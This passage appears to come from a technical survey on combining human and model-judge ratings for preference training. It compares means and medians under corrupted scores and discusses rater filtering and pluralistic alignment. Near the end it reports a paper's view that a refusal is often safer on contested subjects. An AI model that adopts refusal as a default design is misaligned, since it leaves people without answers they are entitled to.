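where $\alpha$ is a small number that sets how quickly weights change.

Your expected squared error is always lowest when you report your true belief. If you believe that the first answer has a 60% chance of being better and you report 0.6, your expected squared error is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. If you report 1, it is $0.4 \times 1^2 = 0.4$.

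Other reasonable-looking rules lack this property. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a rule that gives a rater a weight of 1 if their error is at most 0.2, a half if it is larger but at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who thinks an outcome is 60% likely expects a weight of 0.3 from honestly reporting 0.6, but 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

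Their method gradually shifts the weight to the most accurate labeler. With $N$ labelers and $T$ rounds, its average squared error exceeds that of the best single labeler by at most $3\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$. This bound is about 0.12 for five labelers after 500 rounds, and it shrinks with more rounds. A plain mean or median has no such guarantee. If one labeler is always right and two always report 0.5, the median is always 0.5 and its squared error stays at 0.25.

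According to the 2024 paper, even the median isn't strategyproof here, because these labelers want the system to use their own report. Each tries to guess where the median will be, so they can all end up reporting the same number whatever they believe. Moulin's result doesn't apply because it assumes that raters want the median to be close to their own view.

The 2026 paper extends the method to developers who can collect only one report per round and to cases where the check itself is sometimes wrong. If the check is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the labeler's best lie differs from their belief by at most $\varepsilon$. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. With one report per round, the chance of choosing that worker rose to nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds.

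All this works only if there is a right answer and the developers eventually learn it. Hao and Duan's examples are whether a road is congested and whether a radio channel is busy. Developers have no comparable way to find out whether a joke was in good taste. If they reward agreement with the majority instead, raters have a reason to conform, and the 2026 paper proves that common methods of this kind aren't truthful.

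For matters of opinion, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to payment schemes such as the Bayesian truth serum, which pays people more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions about how people form their predictions, honest answers earn the most on average. But the payment has to outweigh whatever a rater hopes to gain by swaying the system, which could be a lot for someone with a political or commercial stake in its answers.

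## Comparing the three on rating data

The most direct comparison of the three centres on rating data is the RoPoLL study, in which Acharya and colleagues tested them on panels of language models. They had 13 open-weight models, ranging from 4 to 675 billion parameters, score the same material with the same rubric. They formed four panels of three judges from these models.

| Dataset | Samples | Scores per sample | Source of the reference scores |
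|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 1,000 | 5, from 0 to 4 | human raters |
| UltraFeedback | 1,000 | 4, from 1 to 5 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer3 | 100 | 1, from −4 to 4 | human preferences |

They then replaced a share of the judges' score vectors, from 0 to 50%, with bad ones of four kinds:

- Zeros: every score is 0, as when software can't read a judge's output.
- Inverted: the true scores are mirrored, so that on a scale from 0 to 4 a 3 becomes a 1.
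- Random corners: each score is set at random to the top or bottom of the scale.
- Wild values: each score is the true one plus 10, plus a random number that is occasionally enormous.

Each judge's rating of each sample had the same chance of being replaced, so a panel could have no bad ratings on one sample and two on the next. The measure of success was the root-mean-square error (RMSE) against the reference scores.

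With wild values, the mean's error was ten to a thousand times that of the geometric median, while the coordinate-wise median did about as well as the geometric median. The largest gap was on HelpSteer2 at a 40% rate, where the mean was off by about 4,951 and the geometric median by about 9.2.

With random corners, the geometric median beat the mean at every rate from 10% up. On HelpSteer2 at a 30% rate, one panel's error was 1.18 with the geometric median, about 19% lower than the 1.45 with the mean. Random corners were the only kind of error for which the coordinate-wise median did worse than the geometric median. With zeros and inverted scores, the mean and the geometric median were within about 0.3 of each other.

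With no added errors, the geometric median's RMSE was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and the median difference was 0.9%. Acharya and colleagues consider this a small loss of accuracy in exchange for protection against errors, and they recommend the geometric median as the default for panels of model judges.

They also point out that the panel with an error of 1.18 has only 38 billion parameters in total, while Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion, had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. But with a single judge, there are no other ratings to offset the bad ones. The same panel had an error of 1.45 with a plain mean, so about a quarter of its advantage over the large model came from having three judges.

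### When two of the three judges are bad

A panel of three can withstand one bad judge with either median, but many panels had two or three bad judges at the higher rates in this experiment.

Suppose there are three judges. The bad ones report all zeros, and the good ones report the true score vector, which is at a distance $D$ from zero. With one, two or three bad judges, the mean is off by $D/3$, $2D/3$ or $D$. Both medians are exactly right with one bad judge and off by $D$ with two or three.

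| Share of bad ratings | Panels with at least two bad judges | RMSE of the mean | RMSE of either median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.20 $D$ | 0.17 $D$ |
| 20% | 10% | 0.31 $D$ | 0.32 $D$ |
| 30% | 22% | 0.40 $D$ | 0.46 $D$ |
| 40% | 35% | 0.49 $D$ | 0.59 $D$ |
| 50% | 50% | 0.58 $D$ | 0.71 $D$ |

The medians do better than the mean only when fewer than one rating in six is bad. This may be why the experiment found so little difference between the centres with zeros. A larger panel would have helped the medians, since a panel of five can withstand two bad judges.

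The same reasoning helps to explain the results with random corners. Acharya and colleagues say that the coordinate-wise median did worse there because it doesn't account for odd combinations of scores. But a single judge at a random corner is much like a single judge at zero, and the two medians did equally well with zeros. The difference is larger with two bad judges, because two who report zeros are at the same point, while two at random corners usually aren't.

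Suppose the truth is 2 on each of five scores, the good judges report exactly that, and the bad ones pick corners at random. The average squared distance from the truth, over all five scores, is then:

| Bad judges out of three | Mean | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 10 | 3.2 |

With two bad judges, the coordinate-wise median goes to the end of the scale on every score where they happen to agree, which is half the scores on average. The geometric median does better because the two bad judges pull it in different directions and partly cancel out. If they both chose the same corner, both medians would land on it, at a squared distance of 20, and the mean would do better, at a squared distance of 8.9.

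So the geometric median's one clear advantage over the coordinate-wise median probably depends on bad judges making unrelated errors, but models that share training data may well make the same errors. HelpSteer3 provides no evidence on this because it has a single score per sample, which makes the two medians identical.

### How realistic the errors were

The dramatic results with wild values matter least in practice. More than nine in ten of these values fall outside HelpSteer2's scale of 0 to 4, so a program that rejects impossible scores would catch nearly every bad vector of five scores. The geometric median was also useless here, with an error of 9.2, since always answering 2 without reading anything is never off by more than 2.

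Zeros do occur naturally, but a 30% rate is about fifty times the average rate of unreadable output on HelpSteer2. Only the smallest judge failed that often, and only on the multilingual HelpSteer3 samples. At the average HelpSteer2 rate, two of the three judges would fail together about once in 10,000 samples if failures were independent. UltraFeedback had practically no such failures.

Bias is more common. On UltraFeedback, Acharya and colleagues found that some models score consistently low and others consistently high, but no model's average bias on any attribute reached a full point. These biases remained when the researchers added no errors, and in at least half of those comparisons the mean was slightly more accurate than the geometric median. The accuracy measure may have given the mean a small advantage, since RMSE squares the errors and the HelpSteer2 reference scores are averages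 of human ratings.

As a control, the researchers replaced some ratings with the true score plus random noise (standard deviation 0.8) to check that the medians' advantage comes from biased ratings and not from merely imprecise ones. All three centres became more accurate as the share of noisy ratings rose, and the mean was the most accurate by a small margin.

The improvement suggests that the noisy ratings were too accurate. Noise of that size produces an average absolute error of about 0.64, while the best judge's lowest error on any UltraFeedback attribute was 0.67. The control therefore replaced real judges with more accurate ones, and it doesn't show how well the centres work when a judge is unbiased but careless.

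### Other panels of models

Several other projects combine model judges' ratings by taking the median of each score separately. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems conduct legal consultations, uses the median of three judges and compares it with the mean on 168,383 sets of three scores. In the two categories that require the most professional judgement, switching to the mean would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

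Many of these scores come from yes/no decisions. If two judges decide that a legal memo meets a requirement and the third disagrees, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67, a score that no judge gave. This is a reason to prefer the median when a requirement is either met or not. But the comparison has no independent answer key, so it shows how often the choice of centre matters, not which centre is more accurate.

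*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) has five models rate the harm in medical answers and takes the median on each dimension. When at most two models are unreliable, the median is only guaranteed to stay between the lowest and highest reliable scores. The paper states that it equals the median of the other three models' scores, which is too strong. If the reliable models give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the other two give 1, the median of all five is 0.3, not 0.2.

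*SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training with preferences labelled by models, suggests using a median or a trimmed mean when one model occasionally gives extreme values.

### How HelpSteer2 combined its human raters

No published study appears to have compared all three centres on ratings from people. The available evidence addresses related questions, such as what dataset builders do when raters disagree.

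For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues hired about 1,000 raters in the United States through Scale AI. Three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than 2. Each response had 3.41 raters on average, so about a fifth of the responses needed the extra two.

Wang and colleagues explain in their slides on the dataset why they didn't average all the ratings. With five raters, one or two often differed drastically from the rest. Scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 have a mean of 0.8, which they considered noise. They instead averaged the three ratings that agreed most, which gives 0 in this example. If even those three differed by more than 2 on helpfulness, the team dropped both responses to the prompt, which removed about 10% of the samples.

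The median of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 is also 0, but the two rules can differ when raters form camps. If the scores are 0, 0, 1, 4 and 4, the three closest are 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.33. If the middle rater changes from 1 to 3, the three closest become 3, 4 and 4, and the average jumps to 3.67. The same change moves the median from 1 to 3 and the mean from 1.8 to 2.2. So averaging the closest three can be even less stable than taking the median.

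Filtering raises agreement whether or not it removes errors, so the rise in agreement described earlier doesn't prove that the filters worked. If raters picked scores from 0 to 4 at random, their agreement would be 0 on the measure that Wang and colleagues used. Keeping only the responses whose three scores span at most 2 points would raise it to 0.5. That filter would discard nearly half of the random responses, so its effect on agreement in HelpSteer2, where it discarded a tenth, must have been much smaller.

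The last step also barely raised agreement on scores unrelated to helpfulness. Agreement rose by 0.085 on helpfulness but by only 0.012 on verbosity. It rose nearly as much on correctness as on helpfulness because the two are almost the same score, with a correlation of 0.94. A geometric median of these five scores therefore has the double-counting problem described earlier.

### Learning each rater's habits

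All three centres ignore who gave which rating. Kagrecha and colleagues tested how much this loses. They asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they feel discussing politics at family gatherings. The workers answered on a scale from −5 to 5, and every worker answered every question, which is rare in rating data.

The researchers randomly split the workers into an input group of 20 and a target group of 19. They compared two methods for predicting how the target group's answers to a question were distributed, using only a few people from the input group. The simple method adjusts the distribution of the input answers towards the usual distribution for all questions. The other is a small neural network that learns from other questions how each person's answers relate to the target group's.

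| Scale | Reduction in the number of raters needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | about 6% |
| 5 points | 44% |
| 11 points | 54% |

On the 5-point scale, for example, the network needed about 10 people to match the simple method with 18.

To estimate what share of people will answer 2 or less, the simple method only counts how many of the input answers are 2 or less, so it discards the difference between a 3 and a 5. The network can learn that a certain person is harsh, so that a 3 from them suggests higher answers from everyone else. On a yes/no scale, the simple method doesn't lose this kind of detail.

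Training the network requires answers from the second group, which costs money. Kagrecha and colleagues work through an example with 10,000 questions and 20 raters each, or 200,000 ratings. With measures of error closer to those in RLHF, the saving on a 5-point scale is 29%, so the network needs 14 raters per question. Training requires 20 extra raters on each of 1,000 questions, which brings the total to 160,000 ratings and reduces the saving to 20%.

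This study doesn't show which centre is best, since it predicts a whole distribution and has one score per question. It suggests that correcting for each rater's habits could help more than switching from a mean to a median, at least when the same people rate many items. In most RLHF projects, each person rates only a small part of the data, and the network would need changes to handle so many missing ratings.

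### Treating wrong labels as rare outliers

Robust methods also exist for raters who only choose between two answers. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that a small number of choices are wrong and let the reward model explain them away. For each comparison $i$, they add a correction $\delta_i$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

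$$P(\text{the rater's choice}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} + \delta_i)$$

A large correction $\delta_i$ makes any choice look likely, so the method adds a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$. The best correction is then zero for most comparisons. It is positive only when the reward gap, $r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$, is below $\log(1/\lambda - 1)$, and it equals the shortfall.

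The correction limits how much any one choice can influence the rewards. In ordinary training, a choice's influence is one minus its predicted probability, so it approaches 1 when the model gave that choice a probability near 0. With the correction, it can't exceed $\lambda$. The geometric median similarly limits each rater's influence, but the correction's limit applies to each choice, so someone who labels hundreds of pairs can still have a lot of influence in total.

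Bukharin and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true rewards if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. If a fixed 10% of labels are wrong, their bound on the error does not shrink to zero as the data grow.

The first test of the method used three simulated robots, with labels computed from the true reward and then corrupted in one of three ways. The errors fell mostly on close choices, came from judging only the end of the robot's movement, or fell where the difference was clearest. The method beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 combinations of robot, error type and error rate. The exception had only about 6% wrong labels.

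They then trained Llama 2 7B on existing human preferences, without adding any errors. Claude 3 Sonnet judged how often the result was better than the model before preference training:

| Method | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training (DPO) | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO with corrections | 64.1% | 62.1% |
| DPO after filtering out doubtful labels | 55.1% | 62.6% |

With 800 test prompts per task, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the gains of just over 4 points are promising but not conclusive. Filtering did slightly better on summaries but required twice as much training, and it did worse on dialogue.

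The method gave a positive correction to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Claude 3 agreed with these labels less often than with the rest, which Bukharin and colleagues take as evidence that the corrected labels are errors. But the same family of models also judged the final results, so a human preference that Claude doesn't share would look like an error in both checks.

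Some later work focuses on the raters instead. Examples include the strategyproof training methods and the reliability estimates in earlier sections.

### A test on your own ratings

No published comparison covers human raters, so anyone choosing among the three should test them on their own data. The test requires individual, unfiltered ratings and more raters per answer than a normal panel has. Ten raters on each of a few hundred answers would be a reasonable start.

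It's worth first checking whether the choice can matter at all. For each answer, add up the variances of the scores and take the square root. This is the limit given earlier for the gap between the mean and the coordinate-wise median, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that it holds for the geometric median too. If the result is 0.3 points for most answers, switching from the mean to a median will move most results by at most 0.3. Otherwise, proceed as follows:

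1. For each answer, pick a panel at random, of the size you'll use in practice. Set the other raters aside.
2. Compute the three centres of the panel and measure how far each is from the raters you set aside.
3. Replace one panel member's scores with a plausible error and measure again. Then do the same with two members.
4. Repeat with many random panels and average the results.

The errors should resemble ones that occur in your data. Good candidates are a form that defaults to zero, a rater who gives everything top marks, a scale read backwards on one attribute, and ratings that belong to a different answer. With two bad raters, their errors should be unrelated in some tests and identical in others, since the RoPoLL results suggest that this affects the ranking of the medians. It also helps to have one rater exaggerate on every answer from one system, because these errors don't average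 out.

Reporting results separately for zero, one and two bad raters avoids mixing panels that a median can handle with panels that it can't, as the overall error rate did in RoPoLL. You can then weight the results by how often each case occurs. If 5% of ratings are bad and the errors are independent, a panel of five has no bad raters 77% of the time, one 20% of the time and two about 2% of the time.

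The original five raters from the worked example can illustrate the test. Three form the panel, with ratings (6,7), (8,7) and (7,6). The two set aside gave (7,8) and (7,7), which have a mean of (7,7.5). The error replaces the panel's (8,7) with (0,0).

| Centre | Without the error | Distance from (7,7.5) | With the error | Distance from (7,7.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (7,6.67) | 0.83 | (4.33,4.33) | 4.14 |
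| Coordinate-wise median | (7,7) | 0.50 | (6,6) | 1.80 |
| Geometric median | (7,6.42) | 1.08 | (6.21,6.21) | 1.51 |

The geometric median moves from last place to first when the error is included. One panel isn't enough to rank the methods, because a different split of the same five raters could give another order, so the test needs many panels and many answers.

The distance measure used on the held-out raters can also decide which centre does best, since each centre has an advantage on the distance it minimises. The main measure should suit the purpose and be chosen before anyone sees the results, and the other two should be reported as well. If a median beats the mean even on squared distance, the bad ratings distort the mean enough to outweigh its advantage on that measure.

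Average error can also hide rare large errors, so the comparison should count how often each centre is off by more than a point. If the ratings will be used to rank AI systems, it should also measure how often the injected errors change the ranking. The three centres may differ on many individual answers and still put the systems in the same order.

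## Telling a bad rater from a dissenting minority

Suppose five raters score an answer on two attributes, each from 0 to 10. Three give it (2,2) and two give it (8,8). The coordinate-wise median is (2,2), because three of the five scores on each attribute are 2. The geometric median is also (2,2), because most of the raters gave exactly those scores. The mean is (4.4,4.4), which no rater gave. If one rater then switches from (2,2) to (8,8), both medians move to (8,8), while the mean moves by only 1.2 on each attribute, to (5.6,5.6).

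Whether the medians did well on the original panel depends on why two raters gave scores of (8,8). Ignoring those scores was right if a faulty form produced them, but if the raters had thought carefully about the answer, it meant ignoring 40% of the panel. The medians resist outliers because their breakdown point of one half limits how far any minority can move the centre, and that limit applies to honest minorities too.

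Under Minsker's bound, a minority can move the geometric median less when the majority agree more closely, whether or not the minority is sincere. If the three raters had given (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1) instead of all giving (2,2), the geometric median would be about (2.58,2.58) and the coordinate-wise median would be (3,3).

No formula that uses only the five ratings can solve this. Suppose we want (2,2) if the two raters' scores are errors and (4.4,4.4) if they are sincere. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the formula must return the same point. Since the two right answers are 3.39 apart, that point will be at least half that distance, about 1.70, from one of them. To do better, we need to know something about the raters besides these scores.

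### How each centre can misrepresent a split

The argument for the mean is that it counts how strongly people feel. The argument for a median is that it follows the majority, and that raters can't pull it towards them just by exaggerating, at least when there is a single score. Three panels with one score each show what gets lost:

| Ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 8, 8 | 4.4 | 2 |
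| 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.4 | 2 |

The split panel has the same mean as a panel where everybody is lukewarm and the same median as one where everybody dislikes the answer.

The mean's mistake is worse when the score describes what a system should do. If 2 means refusing a request and 8 means helping fully, a partly helpful answer at 4.4 may suit neither group. The median's mistake is worse when the same raters are outvoted every time. If the same 40% of raters dissent on 1,000 answers, they may have no influence on any of them.

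### Looking at the ratings first

A sensible first step is to plot the ratings, or to cluster them if there are too many scores to plot. Clustering software will find two groups in almost any data. For example, if ratings on one score follow a normal curve, with no camps, splitting them at the average accounts for 64% of their variance. Real camps should account for much more than that, though in a small panel even a high figure can be due to chance.

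A tight cluster of ratings doesn't prove that the raters are sincere, because ten blank forms that default to zero would also produce one. A group at exactly (0,0) is more suspicious than one whose members gave similar but not identical scores.

Collecting more ratings can help, because occasional slips become a small share of the ratings while a real split remains. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their disagreement persisted as more ratings came in, and noise alone couldn't explain it.

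Asking raters for their reasons also helps. In HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, annotators marked the words that led them to choose a label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looks at posts that some annotators labeled hateful and others merely offensive. For each pair of annotators who chose different labels, it divides the number of words that both marked by the number that either marked. This overlap was at least 0.3 for 73% of the pairs and above 0.5 for 58%. Some pairs marked exactly the same words. Most of these annotators apparently saw the same evidence but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. The overlap doesn't prove that they read carefully, though, because even a careless reader would probably mark an obvious slur.

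### Checking the rater

The next check is whether a rater is paying attention, which we can test without using their opinions on disputed items. One way is to show some items twice. Someone who picks at random from five options will repeat a given answer 20% of the time, and has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of repeating at least eight out of ten. Someone who always clicks the same option will repeat all ten, so we also need to check that the rater's answers vary across items.

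*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a project that used checks of this kind. In its smaller part, DICES-350, 123 people in the United States each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The team removed 19 of these raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Just over 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", so someone who always clicked "safe" without reading anything would have agreed with most of them.

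Disagreement with the majority is a poor sign of carelessness. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested this on DICES-350 and on a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of whom had already been marked as spammers. They ranked raters by three common measures of reliability and removed the lowest-ranked ones. Assuming that nobody is a spammer is correct for 85% of the raters in DICES-350 and 81% in the survey. None of the measures beat this accuracy on the survey. Two did on DICES-350, but only when removing fewer than 10% of the raters, and they worked best at 2–4%.

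The measures often removed honest dissenters instead of spammers. Once they had removed more than about 5% of raters, the average ratings moved away from those of the honest raters. Most spammers' answers looked like anyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer randomly. The DICES team had used identical answers as a reason for removing people, so for that dataset the result partly follows from the team's own criterion.

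Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding test questions with known answers and information such as the time spent on each item. The test questions have to be unambiguous. In DICES-350, safety experts also labelled every conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them (30% where the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and 4% the reverse). If the developers had used those conversations as test questions, they would have failed most of the crowd for disagreeing with an expert.

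Raters who fail fair control questions can be excluded whatever their opinions are, but those who pass should be kept even if their ratings are far from everyone else's. These checks won't catch a strategic rater, who can answer every control question correctly and lie only where it matters.

### Does the dissent recur?

A careless rater's mistakes are usually scattered, while a person with a different view should dissent repeatedly on the same kind of item. An analyst can check for this pattern by randomly splitting all the items of one kind, such as jokes about religion, into two halves and computing each rater's average difference from the other raters in each half. If the differences are only noise, the averages for the two halves will be unrelated. With 20 items in each half and a typical error of one point, chance alone produces average differences of about 0.22, so a rater who averages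 a full point lower than the others in both halves is probably not just making random mistakes.

Comparing a rater's scores across different kinds of item then helps to explain the pattern. Someone who rates everything a point lower than the other raters do may be strict, and subtracting that rater's usual difference will correct for it. Someone who gives lower ratings only to jokes about religion more likely has a view about them. A rater who reads the scale backwards will also disagree consistently, but control questions should reveal the mistake.

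It is hard to tell a bad rater from a dissenting minority when raters don't share items. The PRISM participants mostly wrote their own prompts, but Kirk and colleagues found some groups of prompts with the same meaning. In one group, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. People whose prompts had the same meaning still preferred different answers, so differences in their questions don't fully explain their disagreement. But their preferences may not form a stable personal pattern, since knowing the rater hardly helped Eldagla and colleagues predict choices on PRISM.

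### Does it follow group membership?

If people with a shared background agree with each other more than with outsiders, separate random mistakes are an unlikely explanation. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measure this with the ratio

$$\frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}$$

which is about 1 if membership makes no difference. To see whether a higher ratio could be chance, they shuffle the raters' demographic profiles many times, leaving the ratings alone, and count how often the shuffled groups score as high.

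In DICES-350, after the removals, neither age nor gender made a significant difference alone. Race did for one group, Latine raters, with a ratio of 1.14. Combinations of race and gender mattered more:

| Group | Raters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.54 |

White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. The table gives the ratio of each group's internal agreement to its agreement with outsiders, and only the ratio for white men, which comes from nine people, remained significant after a correction for testing many groups. A ratio below 1 means that members agree with each other less than with outsiders, so the group probably contains several different views, but it doesn't mean that its members are careless.

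In a larger study, *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in similar numbers from 30 groups, each a combination of gender, age and ethnicity. The participants rated how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. Each image-prompt pair received ratings from 20 to 30 of the groups.

The differences between individuals from different groups were small. The probability that a woman found an image more harmful than a man did was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. A rater's background therefore does little to predict any single rating.

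Small differences can still change a panel's verdict. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly compared the average of five ratings from one group with the average of five from everyone else. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panel usually passed. White panels usually passed 17 that the others flagged. The researchers had picked images that earlier raters disagreed about, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary images.

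Disagreement that follows group lines doesn't prove a sincere difference in values. A bad translation of the instructions could mislead everyone who read it, and they would then agree with each other more than with other raters. A sincere dissenter may also belong to none of the groups the survey asked about. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

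### Estimating error and dissent together

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) combines several of these checks in one statistical model. The model assumes that each group has its own correct label for each item, and that each rater either gives their group's label or, with a probability that differs between raters, ignores the item and answers from habit. It estimates the groups' labels and the raters' reliability at the same time, so it doesn't penalise a rater for agreeing with their own group against the majority.

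On artificial data with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, the new model's estimates of rater reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older model that assumes one correct label for everybody. The new model had an advantage because the artificial raters behaved exactly as it assumes. On real politeness ratings, an AI model trained on the new model's estimates predicted each group's answers better than models trained on majority votes or raw ratings. On offensiveness ratings, training on those estimates made no significant difference.

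The smaller the minority, the more ratings each item needs to recover its view. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five ratings per item were enough to do this with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 weren't enough. One reason is that a panel often includes nobody from the minority. If raters are assigned at random, a panel of five includes someone from a 10% group only 41% of the time, and a panel of 15 does so 79% of the time. Recruiting more people from the minority is cheaper than enlarging every panel.

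### Reporting the distribution

If the checks suggest a real split, the simplest alternative to a single centre is to report the share of ratings in each camp, for example "60% near (2,2), 40% near (8,8)". Developers can also train a model to predict these shares instead of one label. The shares should describe whole score vectors, because two equal camps at (2,2) and (8,8) produce the same histogram for each score as two equal camps at (2,8) and (8,2).

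Estimating the distribution of ratings accurately takes many raters. An estimated share of 40% has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five raters and 5 points with 100. The distribution also includes any careless ratings that the earlier checks missed.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Lam and colleagues proposed another approach, jury learning, in 2022. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge an item. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six people from one group and six from another, and the system uses the jurors' predicted verdicts. The developer can give a small group a larger share of the seats than it has of the raters, and anyone can see how many seats it has.

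Somebody has to choose the jury, and when the two camps disagree, that choice can decide the result. With three jurors from the first camp and two from the second, the median is (2,2), and with the numbers reversed it is (8,8). Ivey and colleagues also point out that methods that learn from every individual rating don't account for mistakes or hostile raters. If a rater was careless, a model trained on their ratings will predict careless verdicts too.

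### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF in 2024. It estimates a separate reward for each group and trains the system to make the lowest group's expected reward as high as possible. In the two-camp example, if people like a result less the further it is from their view, this gives (5,5), which is 4.24 from each camp. The result would be the same if the camps had four people and one, or 99 and one.

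Ignoring group size protects small minorities but removes the protection against bad raters. On a scale without limits, if one bad rater at (1000,1000) counts as a group, the centre moves to (501,501). The developers therefore have to remove bad raters before forming the groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) adds that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that very narrow groups may not have enough data to train on.

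*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes a family of rules that includes the average, the minimum and compromises between them. Using one of these rules normally means retraining the system whenever the rule's settings change, which takes a lot of computation. The paper's methods reduce this computation by breaking the problem into a series of ordinary weighted averages. The paper also proposes preparing a small portfolio of systems, so that for almost any rule in the family at least one of them is nearly the best. People still have to choose a rule, but they can compare actual systems first.

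### Several reward functions

Halpern and colleagues propose training several reward functions instead of one. For every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward functions that score the first higher should match the share of people who prefer it, a property they call pairwise calibration. If 60% of people prefer a cautious answer, reward functions with 60% of the total weight should score it higher.

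A few reward functions are enough to approximately match the share of people who prefer each answer. Suppose we could pick $k$ people at random and use their true rewards. If a share $p$ of the population prefers the first answer, the share among those $k$ people has a variance of $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 people, the average squared error is at most 0.01, so the typical error is at most 10 percentage points, however large the population is.

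In practice nobody knows those rewards, so Halpern and colleagues train the functions one at a time. The first learns from the share of votes for each answer. They train each later function mainly on the pairs where the existing set is furthest from the votes, then adjust all the weights. They tested this on four datasets, three with human ratings and one with scores from models. Two to four functions usually matched the votes better than any single reward function could if it always picked a winner, and the gains tapered off at about six.

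The method doesn't require a record of who cast which vote, which protects privacy but loses information. If half the people prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, the vote shares are the same whether those are the same half or opposite halves. Matching the votes on pairs also doesn't guarantee the right share of first choices among three or more answers. Each function has to be trained separately, as does each system trained on it. If 5% of votes are mistakes, the functions are trained to reproduce those too.

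Halpern and colleagues prove that dropping reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often reduces calibration only slightly. This would keep out some extreme or harmful views, but it would also exclude a small minority that sincerely disagrees with nearly everyone on most questions.

### When the system has to do one thing

Some systems don't have to settle on one point. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, letting them choose a version of the system, or picking a reward function at random for each request, in proportion to its weight. Random choice gives each view its share over many requests, but it treats people unequally. With a 60–40 split, two people who ask the same question would get answers from different camps 48% of the time. For highly contested subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

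Other systems have to settle on one action. An image filter either blocks a picture or shows it, and a company that offers a single default model has to pick one. In PRISM's US sample, even the most popular of the 21 models had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among the four they saw, so any choice would have disappointed most people at least some of the time.

The average can also hide which groups do worse. Kirk and colleagues simulated choosing a model for everybody by taking the one that 100 people rated highest on average. When all 100 were white, the population as a whole tended to do better than when the 100 were representative, but non-white people did worse. Reporting results by group would have revealed this, while an overall average would have made the all-white panel look better.

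A developer who has to return one point for the five raters can still publish the split next to it, along with the checks that the two dissenters passed and the distance between the result and their view. That distance is 8.49 if the system acts on (2,2), which is exactly the majority's view. Acting on (4.4,4.4) reduces it to 5.09 but puts the result 3.39 from the majority.
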